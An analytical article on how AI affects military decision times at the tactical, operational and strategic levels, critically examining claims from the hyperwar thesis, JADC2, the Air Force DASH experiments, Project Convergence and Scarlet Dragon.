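# Does AI Speed Up Every Level of War? Tactical, Operational and Strategic Decision Times

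## What are the levels of war, and how long do decisions take at each?

Armed forces sort military decisions by scope into three levels of war. At the tactical level, units fight individual engagements. At the operational level, commanders and their staffs plan those engagements and sequence them into a campaign. At the strategic level, political leaders and senior officers set a war's aims, its limits and the resources a country will put into it. Artificial intelligence is now used at all three levels. Modern War Journal's *Autonomy and Innovation in Future War* (2026) describes unmanned systems at the front line and algorithms that inform operational and strategic planning.

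Much of the military interest in AI concerns speed. An AI decision support system, software that gathers data and proposes targets, plans or options for people to approve, can sort sensor data far faster than analysts can. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* describes in general terms how targeting cycles shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds, but gives no measurements. Campaign staffs and cabinets make different kinds of decisions, so faster targeting does not show that they also decide faster.

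### One war at three levels

The Gulf War of 1991 shows how the levels fit together. The political aim of President George H. W. Bush and his allies was to get Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. To achieve this, General Norman Schwarzkopf's headquarters drew up a four-phase campaign that opened with air attacks on Iraq's leadership, communications and air defences and ended with a ground offensive. One tactical action within a single phase of that campaign took place on 13 February, well into the bombing, when two F-117 aircraft struck the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the planners had listed as a command post.

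The bombs killed hundreds of civilians sheltering in the bunker. Senior commanders then began choosing Baghdad targets themselves and cut back the bombing of the city. Tactical events can therefore affect decisions at higher levels, as well as the reverse, roughly as the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes. According to the manual, the upper levels give tactical operations context, without which those operations "devolve into a series of disconnected and unfocused actions", and tactical results keep the higher objectives realistic.

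The operational level, between the tactical and the strategic, is the newest of the three. Aleksandr Svechin, a former tsarist general who taught at the Red Army's academy, coined the term "operational art" in the 1920s, when armies had grown too large for one side to destroy the other in a single battle and commanders needed a way to link many battles to one goal. The US Army added the operational level to its field manual in 1982, while it was preparing to fight successive waves of Soviet forces in Europe. NATO still uses the idea in much the same sense. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) calls operational art "the critical link between strategy and tactics" and adds that commanders with strategic or tactical responsibilities practise it too. The levels therefore classify decisions, and only loosely the people who make them, so a president who picks a single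 building to bomb is making a tactical decision.

NATO's doctrine also helps explain why the operational level is slow. Synchronising a force often requires its parts to agree on a course of action in advance and commit to it, which takes a lot of staff planning and rehearsal. A commander has to weigh the time needed to understand a problem against the need to issue clear direction while it is still useful. Decisions at this level therefore require both analysis and agreement among people and units.

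### The loop and the chain

Two models of military decision-making often come up in arguments about speed. The first is the OODA loop, which NATO credits to Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force. Boyd started from air combat, where a pilot observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it), decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd claimed that the side that completes the loop faster wins, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. A side can therefore gain by speeding up its own loop or by slowing its opponent's, and NATO planners look for ways to interfere with an adversary's loop at every step.

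*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes how AI affects each step differently. Observers once had too little information and now have too much, so software that filters and combines sensor data helps them directly. In the deciding step, simulations can run through more scenarios in less time. In the acting step, autonomous systems can respond within milliseconds. Orientation is harder for AI to support because it draws on experience, training and culture, and a model built on historical data may narrow the range of options a commander considers. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA Loop*, bases his critique on this step, stressing the role of human perception, emotion and rules of thumb in planning for new and uncertain situations. If he is right, orientation is both the step AI helps least and the most important one in Boyd's theory.

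The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually list six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. If the target is a mobile missile launcher, a sensor detects it (find), analysts establish exactly where it is (fix), and someone keeps it in view as it moves (track). A headquarters then chooses a weapon, checks the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when and how units may use force, and approves it (target). An aircraft or missile battery attacks (engage), and analysts look at what remains (assess). The steps mostly follow one another, so their times add up, and software that identifies the launcher in a second doesn't shorten the aircraft's flight time.

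The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) uses the common terms for a person's place in this chain. A system is human-in-the-loop if human control is built in, human-on-the-loop if a person can override it, and human-out-of-the-loop if it has little or no human involvement. An in-the-loop system waits for a person to approve each shot, so that person's reaction time is added to every engagement. An on-the-loop system proceeds unless its supervisor stops it, which removes the human delay but gives the supervisor only a limited time to object. If the machine completes an engagement in five seconds and the supervisor needs ten to understand what is happening, the supervisor has little practical ability to stop it.

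### The hyperwar thesis

In July 2017, John R. Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In a passage quoted by the American Security Project, they defined hyperwar as a type of conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. They forecast that each cycle of the loop would then take almost no time.

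Husain and Allen explained their reasoning more fully in their later book, *Hyperwar*. People tire after making many decisions and then decide badly, while software does not tire and anyone can copy it cheaply onto more machines. They concluded that machine intelligence could provide "an infinite supply of tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". Machines could then coordinate a large group of sensors and weapons, mass them where the enemy was weak, strike, and scatter before reinforcements arrived. Humans would provide broad inputs while machines planned, executed and adapted.

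Read literally, the thesis covers all three levels. Husain was more guarded in his interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that commanders would still supply intent and that the choice to start hostilities "rests with" humans. He expected that a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He also thought the balance was hard to strike, because reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy that decides faster. *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, a follow-up article he wrote with Allen for the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes the speed of future war almost equally to AI intelligence analysis and AI support for command, so even a force whose weapons humans control would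 speed up. The summary of a later talk by Allen and Husain, in *AI Will Change War* (2021), describes automation as "eventually minimizing human control over most decisions", which could still leave a few large decisions to humans.

This was a forecast by two men with a stake in the technology (Allen sat on SparkCognition's board), and their evidence is thin. For the claim about human limits, they rely mainly on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of judges who ruled less carefully when tired and hungry. The finding comes from parole hearings in Israel, and critics have since pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order, which could produce much the same pattern. Even if the finding holds, it concerns people who make many similar decisions in a row, such as operators sorting radar tracks. It doesn't explain why a government takes a long time to decide whether to go to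 war.

### What "faster" can mean

The hyperwar argument slides between a shorter loop and a larger supply of decisions, and it is far from alone in doing so. People use "faster" for at least three different changes:

- **Less time per decision.** The interval between receiving information and acting on it shrinks. This is decision compression in the strict sense.
- **More decisions per hour.** Throughput rises, whether or not any single decision takes less time.
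- **Fewer staff for the same output.** The headquarters produces what it did before with a smaller team.

A team can prepare many targets an hour even when each one takes hours to be approved. If N analysts each need h hours to prepare a target, together they prepare N/h targets an hour. For example, 12 analysts who each need half an hour per target prepare 24 an hour. If every target then waits four hours for a commander's approval, four and a half hours pass between the start of work on a target and permission to strike it.

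If software halves the analysts' work on each target to 15 minutes, the team can prepare 48 targets an hour, or keep preparing 24 with six people. The time from start to permission falls from four and a half hours to four and a quarter, a cut of less than 6 per cent. A spokesman could truthfully describe the same software as doubling output, halving staff or saving a barely noticeable amount of time. But if the commander can clear only 24 targets an hour and the team sends up 48, the queue grows and each target waits longer than before.

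Official language often fails to distinguish between these. *Algorithms of Armageddon* describes the aim of the US Navy's information warfare research centre in the Pacific as helping sailors make "better decisions, faster, with fewer people and fewer mistakes". A system might meet one of these four goals and miss the others. A report that AI let a unit handle ten times as many targets is evidence about throughput, but not about how long each target took.

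### How long decisions take now

At the tactical level, the lowest, the curve of the earth limits how long a ship's crew has to respond to a low-flying missile. A radar mounted 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second in about 30. In that time, the crew must detect the missile, recognise it and fire early enough for the interceptor to reach it.

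At the operational and strategic levels, decision times come from planning cycles and historical cases. US air staffs conventionally take about 72 hours to build an air tasking order, the directive that assigns all air missions for a 24-hour period. Planning a whole air campaign takes longer. In August 1990, a team of US Air Force planners under Colonel John Warden needed about ten days to prepare its first plan for attacking Iraq, and other planners kept revising it until January. Political decision times vary the most. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, President George H. W. Bush took until 8 November to announce that he was sending enough forces for an offensive, and the bombing began on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion.

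| Level | Decision | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Firing on a missile close to the sea surface | Under 30 to 90 seconds | Radar horizon and missile speed |
| Tactical | Finding and striking a target | Hours, said to be shrinking to minutes or seconds | Watson; a general claim, not a measurement |
| Operational | Building one day's air tasking order | About 72 hours | Conventional US planning cycle |
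| Operational | First plan for an air campaign | About 10 days | Warden's team, August 1990 |
| Strategic | Blockading Cuba | 6 days | Kennedy's briefing and announcement, October 1962 |
| Strategic | Preparing an offensive against Iraq | 98 days | Invasion of Kuwait to Bush's announcement, 1990 |

These figures measure different things. The 30 to 90 seconds are a limit set by the attacker. The 98 days include diplomacy, troop movements and a wait to see whether sanctions would work, and instant computer analysis of the options would have shortened none of these. At the strategic level, some of the delay is also time spent making the decision. Kennedy moved faster, but he used the days he had while Soviet leaders did not yet know that he had found the missiles. His advisers spent part of the week debating the options, and moved from favouring an air strike to favouring a blockade.

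Forecasts differ on how AI will change the pattern. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, expected collaboration between people and machines to speed up observation, orientation and decision at all three levels, but expected the faster use of force itself at the tactical and operational levels. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes the strategic use of AI as intelligence analysis and long-term scenarios, where spotting patterns matters more than speed. Watson is more worried. She imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which leaders receive a machine-made brief with confidence scores within minutes, but still cannot be sure who did what. In her account, the speed that makes tactical units more precise also takes away the time leaders need to deliberate and to signal to one another.

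If AI shortened decision times evenly, every level would speed up by roughly the same factor. With a factor of ten, an air tasking order would take about seven hours and a choice like Bush's about ten days. If the compression were uneven, tactical times would shrink while operational and strategic times stayed much as they are, so far more engagements would take place between one political decision and the next.

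## What does joint all-domain command and control try to speed up?

The Pentagon wants faster decisions at all three levels of war, and since 2019 it has pursued them through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). The plan would connect the sensors, weapons and headquarters of every US service, so that commanders can share information and act on it sooner. The "domains" are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The idea grew out of a narrower worry that most units lacked the data to find large numbers of targets and act on them quickly.

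### Data moved by hand

For decades the Pentagon bought weapons and sensors mainly for how well each did its own job, and paid less attention to whether one service's equipment could exchange data with another's. *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the result inside an operations centre. Analysts turn between screens showing information from several systems and retype what they need into yet another system, a process the military calls "swivel chair" analysis. The systems are hard to connect because their data come in different formats and at different levels of secrecy.

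Suppose a Navy aircraft spots a missile launcher that an Army battery is best placed to hit. The battery has to wait each time someone copies the launcher's position from one screen to another. Because the copying doesn't improve anyone's judgement, software can remove this sort of delay with little loss.

Pentagon officials have compared their goal for joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) to the ride-hailing service Uber, according to a Congressional Research Service report that USNI News (2022) republished. Uber matches a passenger with a nearby driver, and JADC2 would match a target with a suitable weapon. Unlike an Uber driver, though, the unit firing the weapon may first need approval from a higher headquarters, a step the analogy leaves out.

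### "Sense, make sense, act"

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and combining data from every domain. "Make sense" means analysing the data so that commanders understand the situation and can predict what an enemy will do. "Act" means making a decision and passing it to the forces. These functions roughly follow Boyd's loop, with orientation under "make sense" and both decision and action under "act".

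The document promises these abilities "at all levels and phases of war". It calls for AI to speed up the commander's decision cycle and for changes to tactical, operational and strategic processes. In a statement to reporters quoted by C4ISRNET (2022), General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, described the aim as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making".

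The strategy's goal is "decision advantage", a phrase the summary uses throughout without formally defining it or giving a unit of measurement. The closest it comes to a definition is that the commander's information and decision cycle should run faster relative to what the adversary can manage. Read this way, decision advantage depends on the speed of both sides, so a US headquarters that cuts a decision from ten hours to five has still fallen behind if its opponent has gone from ten hours to four.

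The strategy also treats faster data as insufficient. It predicts that AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", which are permissions leaders grant in advance, to take effect when a stated event occurs. It calls for subordinates to act on a senior commander's intent when communications fail or there is no time to ask. Both measures save time by removing a request to a higher level, but they don't shorten the senior commander's thinking, which happens earlier instead.

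### Who builds it

JADC2 is a concept that several organisations carry out separately. The Air Force's part is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which links Air Force and Space Force programmes so crews can direct operations from scattered sites. The Navy's is Project Overmatch, a communications and data network for a dispersed fleet. The Army's is Project Convergence, a series of experiments in connecting sensors to weapons. Regional commands also have their own projects, such as Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, which gives planners across the services a shared picture of targets. A Pentagon team has coordinated these efforts since 2020, but it can only recommend how the services spend their money.

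In 2023 the Pentagon added allies and put "Combined" in front of the name, making it CJADC2. Allies bring delays that have little to do with computing. Officials told GAO that the United States might have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan and still be unable to put them on one network, because the two countries had not agreed to share with each other. US secrecy markings also delay sharing, because a marking that closes information to foreigners can be difficult to change even when sharing would help.

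The largest recent change is to the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to apply AI to drone video. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget. The status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to the memo, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg also moved Maven to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and asked for options to place it under a possible CJADC2 program office, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network combined.

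Maven has spread quickly, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The following month the Marine Corps announced a licence covering all its commands. It had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. All this suggests that people retype less than they used to, but user counts don't measure how much sooner anyone decides.

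### The DASH and MASH experiments

The best public figures on decision speed come from a series of Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The ABMS team began them in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each sprint, which lasts about two weeks, software developers watch battle managers (the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation) and write tools to help them. The Air Force has broken command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each sprint covers one part of the process.

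In DASH 1, US and Canadian crews had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield. They first worked through a simulated fight without help, then a similar one with software from four companies and a military team. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell seven-fold and the software produced three times as many valid answers. Henley writes for the Air Force unit that hosts the series, so this is the organisers' own account. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because the crews did the unaided run first.

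In DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and a military team had to choose the best weapon for a target. DASH 3, in September, covered complete courses of action, the plans that set out which aircraft go where, by what route and with what support. US, Canadian and British personnel took part. MASH, in May 2026, joined the tasks from the first three sprints into a chain. One tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces.

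| Experiment | People alone | With software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No time published | Decisions seven times faster | About the same as people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed (see below) |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's options viable |
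| MASH, May 2026 | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | None published |

The DASH 2 row uses numbers that Major General Robert Claude gave Breaking Defense for *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The outlet calculated from them that the machines were about 400 times faster, but this figure compares options per second, so it measures throughput. The wait for a set of options fell from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS team, gave DefenseScoop a third figure, "sixteen-fold faster", and one airman there recalled the unaided process taking about 10 minutes rather than 16. The published accounts do not explain these differences, so they support only the conclusion that the software was much faster.

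Officials also described the errors differently. Ohlund said the software's error rate was "commensurate with human error", and that a single fix would have raised one company's valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude said the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software pairing a target with an infrared-guided weapon while ignoring cloud. Both could be right, since fewer than half of the human crews' options in DASH 3 were viable. Software could match people and still often be wrong.

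Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the machines' options in DASH 3 were viable, against 48 per cent of those from people, but this compares the best of several tools with people in general. Ohlund listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under pressure and the software retained. The winning company had also cleaned up the data and reworked the written guidance for its tool beforehand.

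Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real operations, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would save about 8 per cent of the time. The times in the table also leave out checking. A lieutenant who took part described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", good starting points that someone still had to finish.

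MASH comes closer to a whole process, but its evidence is thinner. The figure of five or six taskings is one captain's estimate, quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). The captain was comparing his team with its own performance a week earlier, before it had practised and before the developers had improved the tools. Another DASH sprint, in which a Space Force member led the crew, added ambiguous problems and rules of engagement that changed during the exercise. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also by Henley, gives no times or error rates for it, although the sprint's conditions would test judgement as well as speed.

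### Can a commander use 6,000 options?

In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each reportedly produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) presents this as a way for commanders to carry out several kill chains at once.

That is about 300 options for each problem. At 30 seconds each, a person would need two and a half hours to review the options for one problem and 50 hours for all 20. No commander could read them all, but no one had to, because the tools ranked their recommendations against the commander's intent and a battle manager would look at the top few.

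A wide search can still help. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor, he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software that checks hundreds of combinations may identify the satellite as an alternative. Ohlund also argues that having many plans in reserve keeps options open as a battle changes.

For the person deciding, though, the quality of the first three options matters far more than having another 297. If 70 per cent of a tool's options are valid and its mistakes are independent of one another, there is only about a one in three chance that the top three are all sound (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The mistakes may well not be independent. A tool that ignores cloud could list three infrared weapons first, and all three would fail for the same reason. Claude's errors were subtle ones of this kind, which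 take expertise to notice, so some of the time saved in producing options may go into checking them.

### GAO's criticisms and the Pentagon's replies

GAO's first complaint is about how the concept is defined. In early 2022, *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022) described JADC2 as a system to connect any sensor to any shooter. A senior Air Force official has since told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Pentagon briefings between 2020 and 2024 variously described the concept as a warfighting function, an ability to connect sensors to decision-makers, and an "art and science of decision-making". They also said that it had no single end-state. In October 2024 the coordinating team listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, which GAO welcomed as a clearer target.

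The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in its 2025 budget, but GAO found no framework for guiding that spending or tracking its results. Officials at several regional commands could not say how their projects contributed. GAO recommended that the Pentagon create such a framework, share lessons from its experiments, and address obstacles such as excessive secrecy.

The Pentagon accepted the second and third recommendations and partly accepted the first. It replied that its existing process for managing related programmes as a group would give the defense secretary the information he needed. GAO agreed that this could largely work, but noted that the Pentagon had not yet fully applied the process to CJADC2. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) web page lists all three recommendations as open.

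A similar exchange followed GAO's 2026 review of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's planned battlefield network. According to DefenseScoop, the Army suggested that a scheduling problem GAO had raised no longer kept it from judging whether it had enough time and money. The Army is seeking nearly $4 billion for the system, and its cost office was still validating the estimate.

### Has anyone measured decision advantage above the tactical level?

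DASH and MASH timed tactical decisions. Ohlund described MASH this way, explaining that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares "the options for the general". The published results cover this preparation but give no times for the general's decision or for enemy decisions. They show that US crews got faster, but not that they were faster than an enemy.

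The Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments come nearer to the operational level. They take place about every three months and use live data on working military networks. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told GAO that methods from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. That is a large gain for a regional headquarters, but it is in the number of targets handled, and the decision on each target is still tactical.

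Another of these experiments concerned campaign planning. Central Command's planners used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a course of action was feasible. After the experiment joined the two data systems, planners could see supply problems at once and adjust the plan as they worked. This is the best evidence in GAO's report that such software can shorten operational decisions. The effect is plausible because planners had been combining data from separate systems by hand, as staff did at lower levels. GAO gives no planning times from before or after the change, but it says other successes are classified, so better measurements may exist that are not public.

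The 2022 summary covers the strategic level in even less detail. Nuclear command, where the president's own decision matters most, is one of its five lines of effort, but the summary describes it in a single sentence, stating that JADC2 will "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command where appropriate.

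## How much time did Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon save?

The most widely quoted figure on AI and military speed comes from Project Convergence, part of the Army's contribution to JADC2. In September 2020, after the project's first round of trials, which ran for weeks in the Arizona desert, Army officials said that new software and networks had cut the time from detecting a target to ordering a strike from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Scarlet Dragon, a separate Army series that started the same year in North Carolina, is the source of three more figures: a target passed to a weapon in under a minute, 20 people matching a team of 2,000, and 1,000 decisions an hour. All four figures concern tactical decisions, but they measure different things.

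### One target at Yuma

Project Convergence grew out of a complaint that Army units could not share data. Lieutenant General James Richardson of Army Futures Command, which develops the Army's new equipment, said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Project Convergence* that the Army's chief of staff had reminded him of a battalion in Afghanistan that joined another division and could not exchange data with it. The first exercise, at Yuma Proving Ground, connected about 30 experimental technologies in a mock land invasion set in 2035.

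C4ISRNET (2020) describes how one target passed through the whole chain. Low-orbit satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State. The station stood in for TITAN, a system the Army was developing to process data from satellites and other sensors. There, an AI program called Prometheus combined the images and picked out a target. Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, so in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm the target. The target then appeared on a digital map for the operators at Yuma.

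A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon based on the terrain, the weapons available, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It also checked that two weapons would not fire at the same target, which operators normally settle by telephone. In this case, it recommended a long-range cannon. The operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometres away.

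The steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight. If the shell averaged 500 metres a second, it flew for 80 seconds. The whole engagement, including the flight, would then have fallen from about 21 minutes to 100 seconds, a factor of about 13 rather than 60. Faster software could save at most another 20 seconds.

### What the 20 seconds measured

C4ISRNET defined the time as running from when a sensor collected data to when a weapon received the order to engage. Officials added that it depended on network quality and on the number of relays between the sensor and the data's destination. Fox News qualified the claim further, reporting that the process had gone from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds "in some cases". This compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

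Other accounts use different start or end points. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, measured the time until the artillery opened fire and claimed only "some success" in keeping it under 20 seconds. AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) gives a figure of 32 seconds and compares it with the time earlier technology took to relay data to soldiers. Government Executive's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020) measures the time until the hit.

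| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | Sensor collects data | Weapon receives order | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | Satellite or drone detects target | Artillery fires | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds |
| AFCEA | Not stated | Data reach soldiers | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Government Executive | Sensor detects target | Weapon hits | 15 minutes | Under 1 minute |
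| Richardson, at CSIS | Soldier sees target | Rounds land | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds", after the 2021 exercise |

All of these are times per engagement, and none measures throughput.

Richardson's 14 minutes, the best explained of the old times, is an average from the National Training Center, the Army's desert exercise ground in California, where soldiers watch a mock enemy come down a valley and call for fire. His "seconds" can't mean 20 seconds for the long cannon shots, because a shell would have to average 2,000 metres a second to land 40 kilometres away in that time, roughly twice the speed at which it leaves the barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence* (2022) cautiously describes the sequence as "supposedly accomplished within 20 seconds".

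The baseline also seems to leave out some of the slowest steps. Lieutenant General Charles Flynn, then the Army's deputy chief of staff, told Government Executive that soldiers in a future war could not wait three hours for a target to enter the targeting cycle and be approved. Three hours is nine times the 20-minute baseline. AFCEA lists help with clearing airspace as a possible later improvement to FIRESTORM. A shell fired 40 kilometres may pass through airspace that friendly aircraft are using. In a war, someone has to check for aircraft and civilians before approving the shot, while on a closed range the Army can keep both away beforehand.

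### The misses and the Army's reply

The Army flew reporters to Yuma for the last day, and they saw several strikes fail. Roque (2020), in *Lessons learned*, wrote for the defence publisher Janes that the 20-second goal was "seemingly achieved", but that people began asking whether the network was a single point of failure after a series of misfires in front of senior leaders. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* explains two of the misses. In one, a drone identified a target and ordered a second drone to drop a glide bomb, which the first drone was supposed to steer over the network. The connection failed and the bomb missed. In the other, a shell from the long-range cannon landed right beside its target and didn't explode.

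Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, replied that the Army had gone to Yuma to speed up the flow of information from the sensor to the weapon, not to test precision weapons. That is a good answer about the shell, because a dud has no bearing on how quickly the order reached the gun. But the glide bomb missed because of a fault in the network, and the 20 seconds depended on the network too, so his answer is a poor one there.

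To get the network working, engineers spent weeks writing code to pass satellite data to weapons, and Murray said that people were rewriting software every night. Accounts differ on whether the Army built the network for the event or adapted one meant for a single brigade. Coffman conceded that the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale", according to Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*. The Army had expected staff to retype data between some systems, but engineers automated the transfer.

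The enemy at Yuma was also easy to fight. Spoehr (2020) noted in *Project Convergence*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that the Army left a live opposing force and jamming until the following year. Developers had trained the recognition software on more than 3.5 million images of vehicles, but Coffman still called it "brittle", especially on the move over rough ground. The FIRESTORM program had only one decision point in 2020, and its manager, Ketula Patel, told AFCEA the next year that her team had no quantified data yet on how well it matched weapons to targets. The 20-second approval time therefore doesn't show that the matches were good.

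Murray's broader defence was that these were experiments. Project Convergence "isn't about always getting it right", he said (Koester, 2020, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*). Its purpose was to find weaknesses before soldiers relied on the equipment in combat. Spoehr praised this attitude but worried that it would not last. He argued that as an experiment grows and attracts more attention, organisers are tempted to turn it into a demonstration with a predetermined result. The Army deserves some credit for openness, since the Air Force, according to Government Executive, mostly kept its own trials from public view and told reporters afterwards what had worked.

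Murray's argument excuses the failures, but it also weakens the headline figure, because a trial of immature equipment can show how fast the chain runs when everything works. To show how fast it would usually run in war, the Army would need a success rate and an average time under attack, which the published accounts of 2020 don't give.

### Harder conditions in 2021

The next edition brought in all the services and grew to about 7,000 people and more than 100 technologies. It replaced the single task of 2020 with seven scenarios of about a week each, including missile defence, resupply and an air assault. On Fridays, the organisers cut off parts of the electromagnetic spectrum to see how well the equipment worked without GPS, satellite links or line-of-sight radio.

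The new problems mostly concerned the volume and format of messages. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the exercise, said at the CSIS event that on some days messages reporting units' own positions took up 96 per cent of the bandwidth. The services used more than 20 message formats, and none of them could report that a strike had destroyed its target. Without that report, an algorithm might keep firing at a wreck, and a faster kill chain would then use up ammunition faster. The participants proposed a new format to prevent this.

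The event's lead analyst said that more than 300 analysts and data collectors recorded the trials. But Richardson announced the speed result only as "seconds", without separate times for the Friday runs. Those times would be the closest thing to wartime evidence from either year.

For 2022, the Army planned to include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and to work up to the level of a multinational task force. Tasks such as supplying a dispersed force belong partly to the operational level. But the times the Army gave for 2020 and 2021 are for single strikes.

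### Scarlet Dragon's first target

The XVIII Airborne Corps is a headquarters at Fort Bragg that commands several Army divisions and deploys at short notice. It began Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in its basement, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The corps' commander at the time, General Michael Kurilla, wanted it to be the Army's first "AI-enabled corps".

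The first target was an inflatable tank in the open. An algorithm found it in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. In an August 2024 talk covered in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. He said the corps could do it in under a minute by the time of the talk.

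This is a time per target, and it looks like an improvement of more than 700 times, but much of that comes from how slow the first attempt was. If soldiers at the National Training Center needed 14 minutes to see a target and hit it, the new method was at first about 50 times slower than an ordinary call for fire, although it could look for targets much farther away. The fair comparison would be with the time staff needed in 2020 to handle the same kind of satellite-detected target by hand, but Cogbill's reported remarks don't give that time. They also don't define "digital target pass", so the minute may cover only sending the target to the weapon, without the search or the approval.

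### How the Maven Smart System works

Between the first test and the later ones, the corps developed the Maven Smart System. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up the original 2017 project under Marine Colonel Drew Cukor. The Army first assigned the project to a military intelligence brigade. Cukor wanted a closer link between intelligence and operations and found allies in Kurilla and in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps' AI officer for artillery. Kurilla judged the developers more by how efficiently the corps found and struck targets than by software milestones. At least 21 companies contributed, working in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

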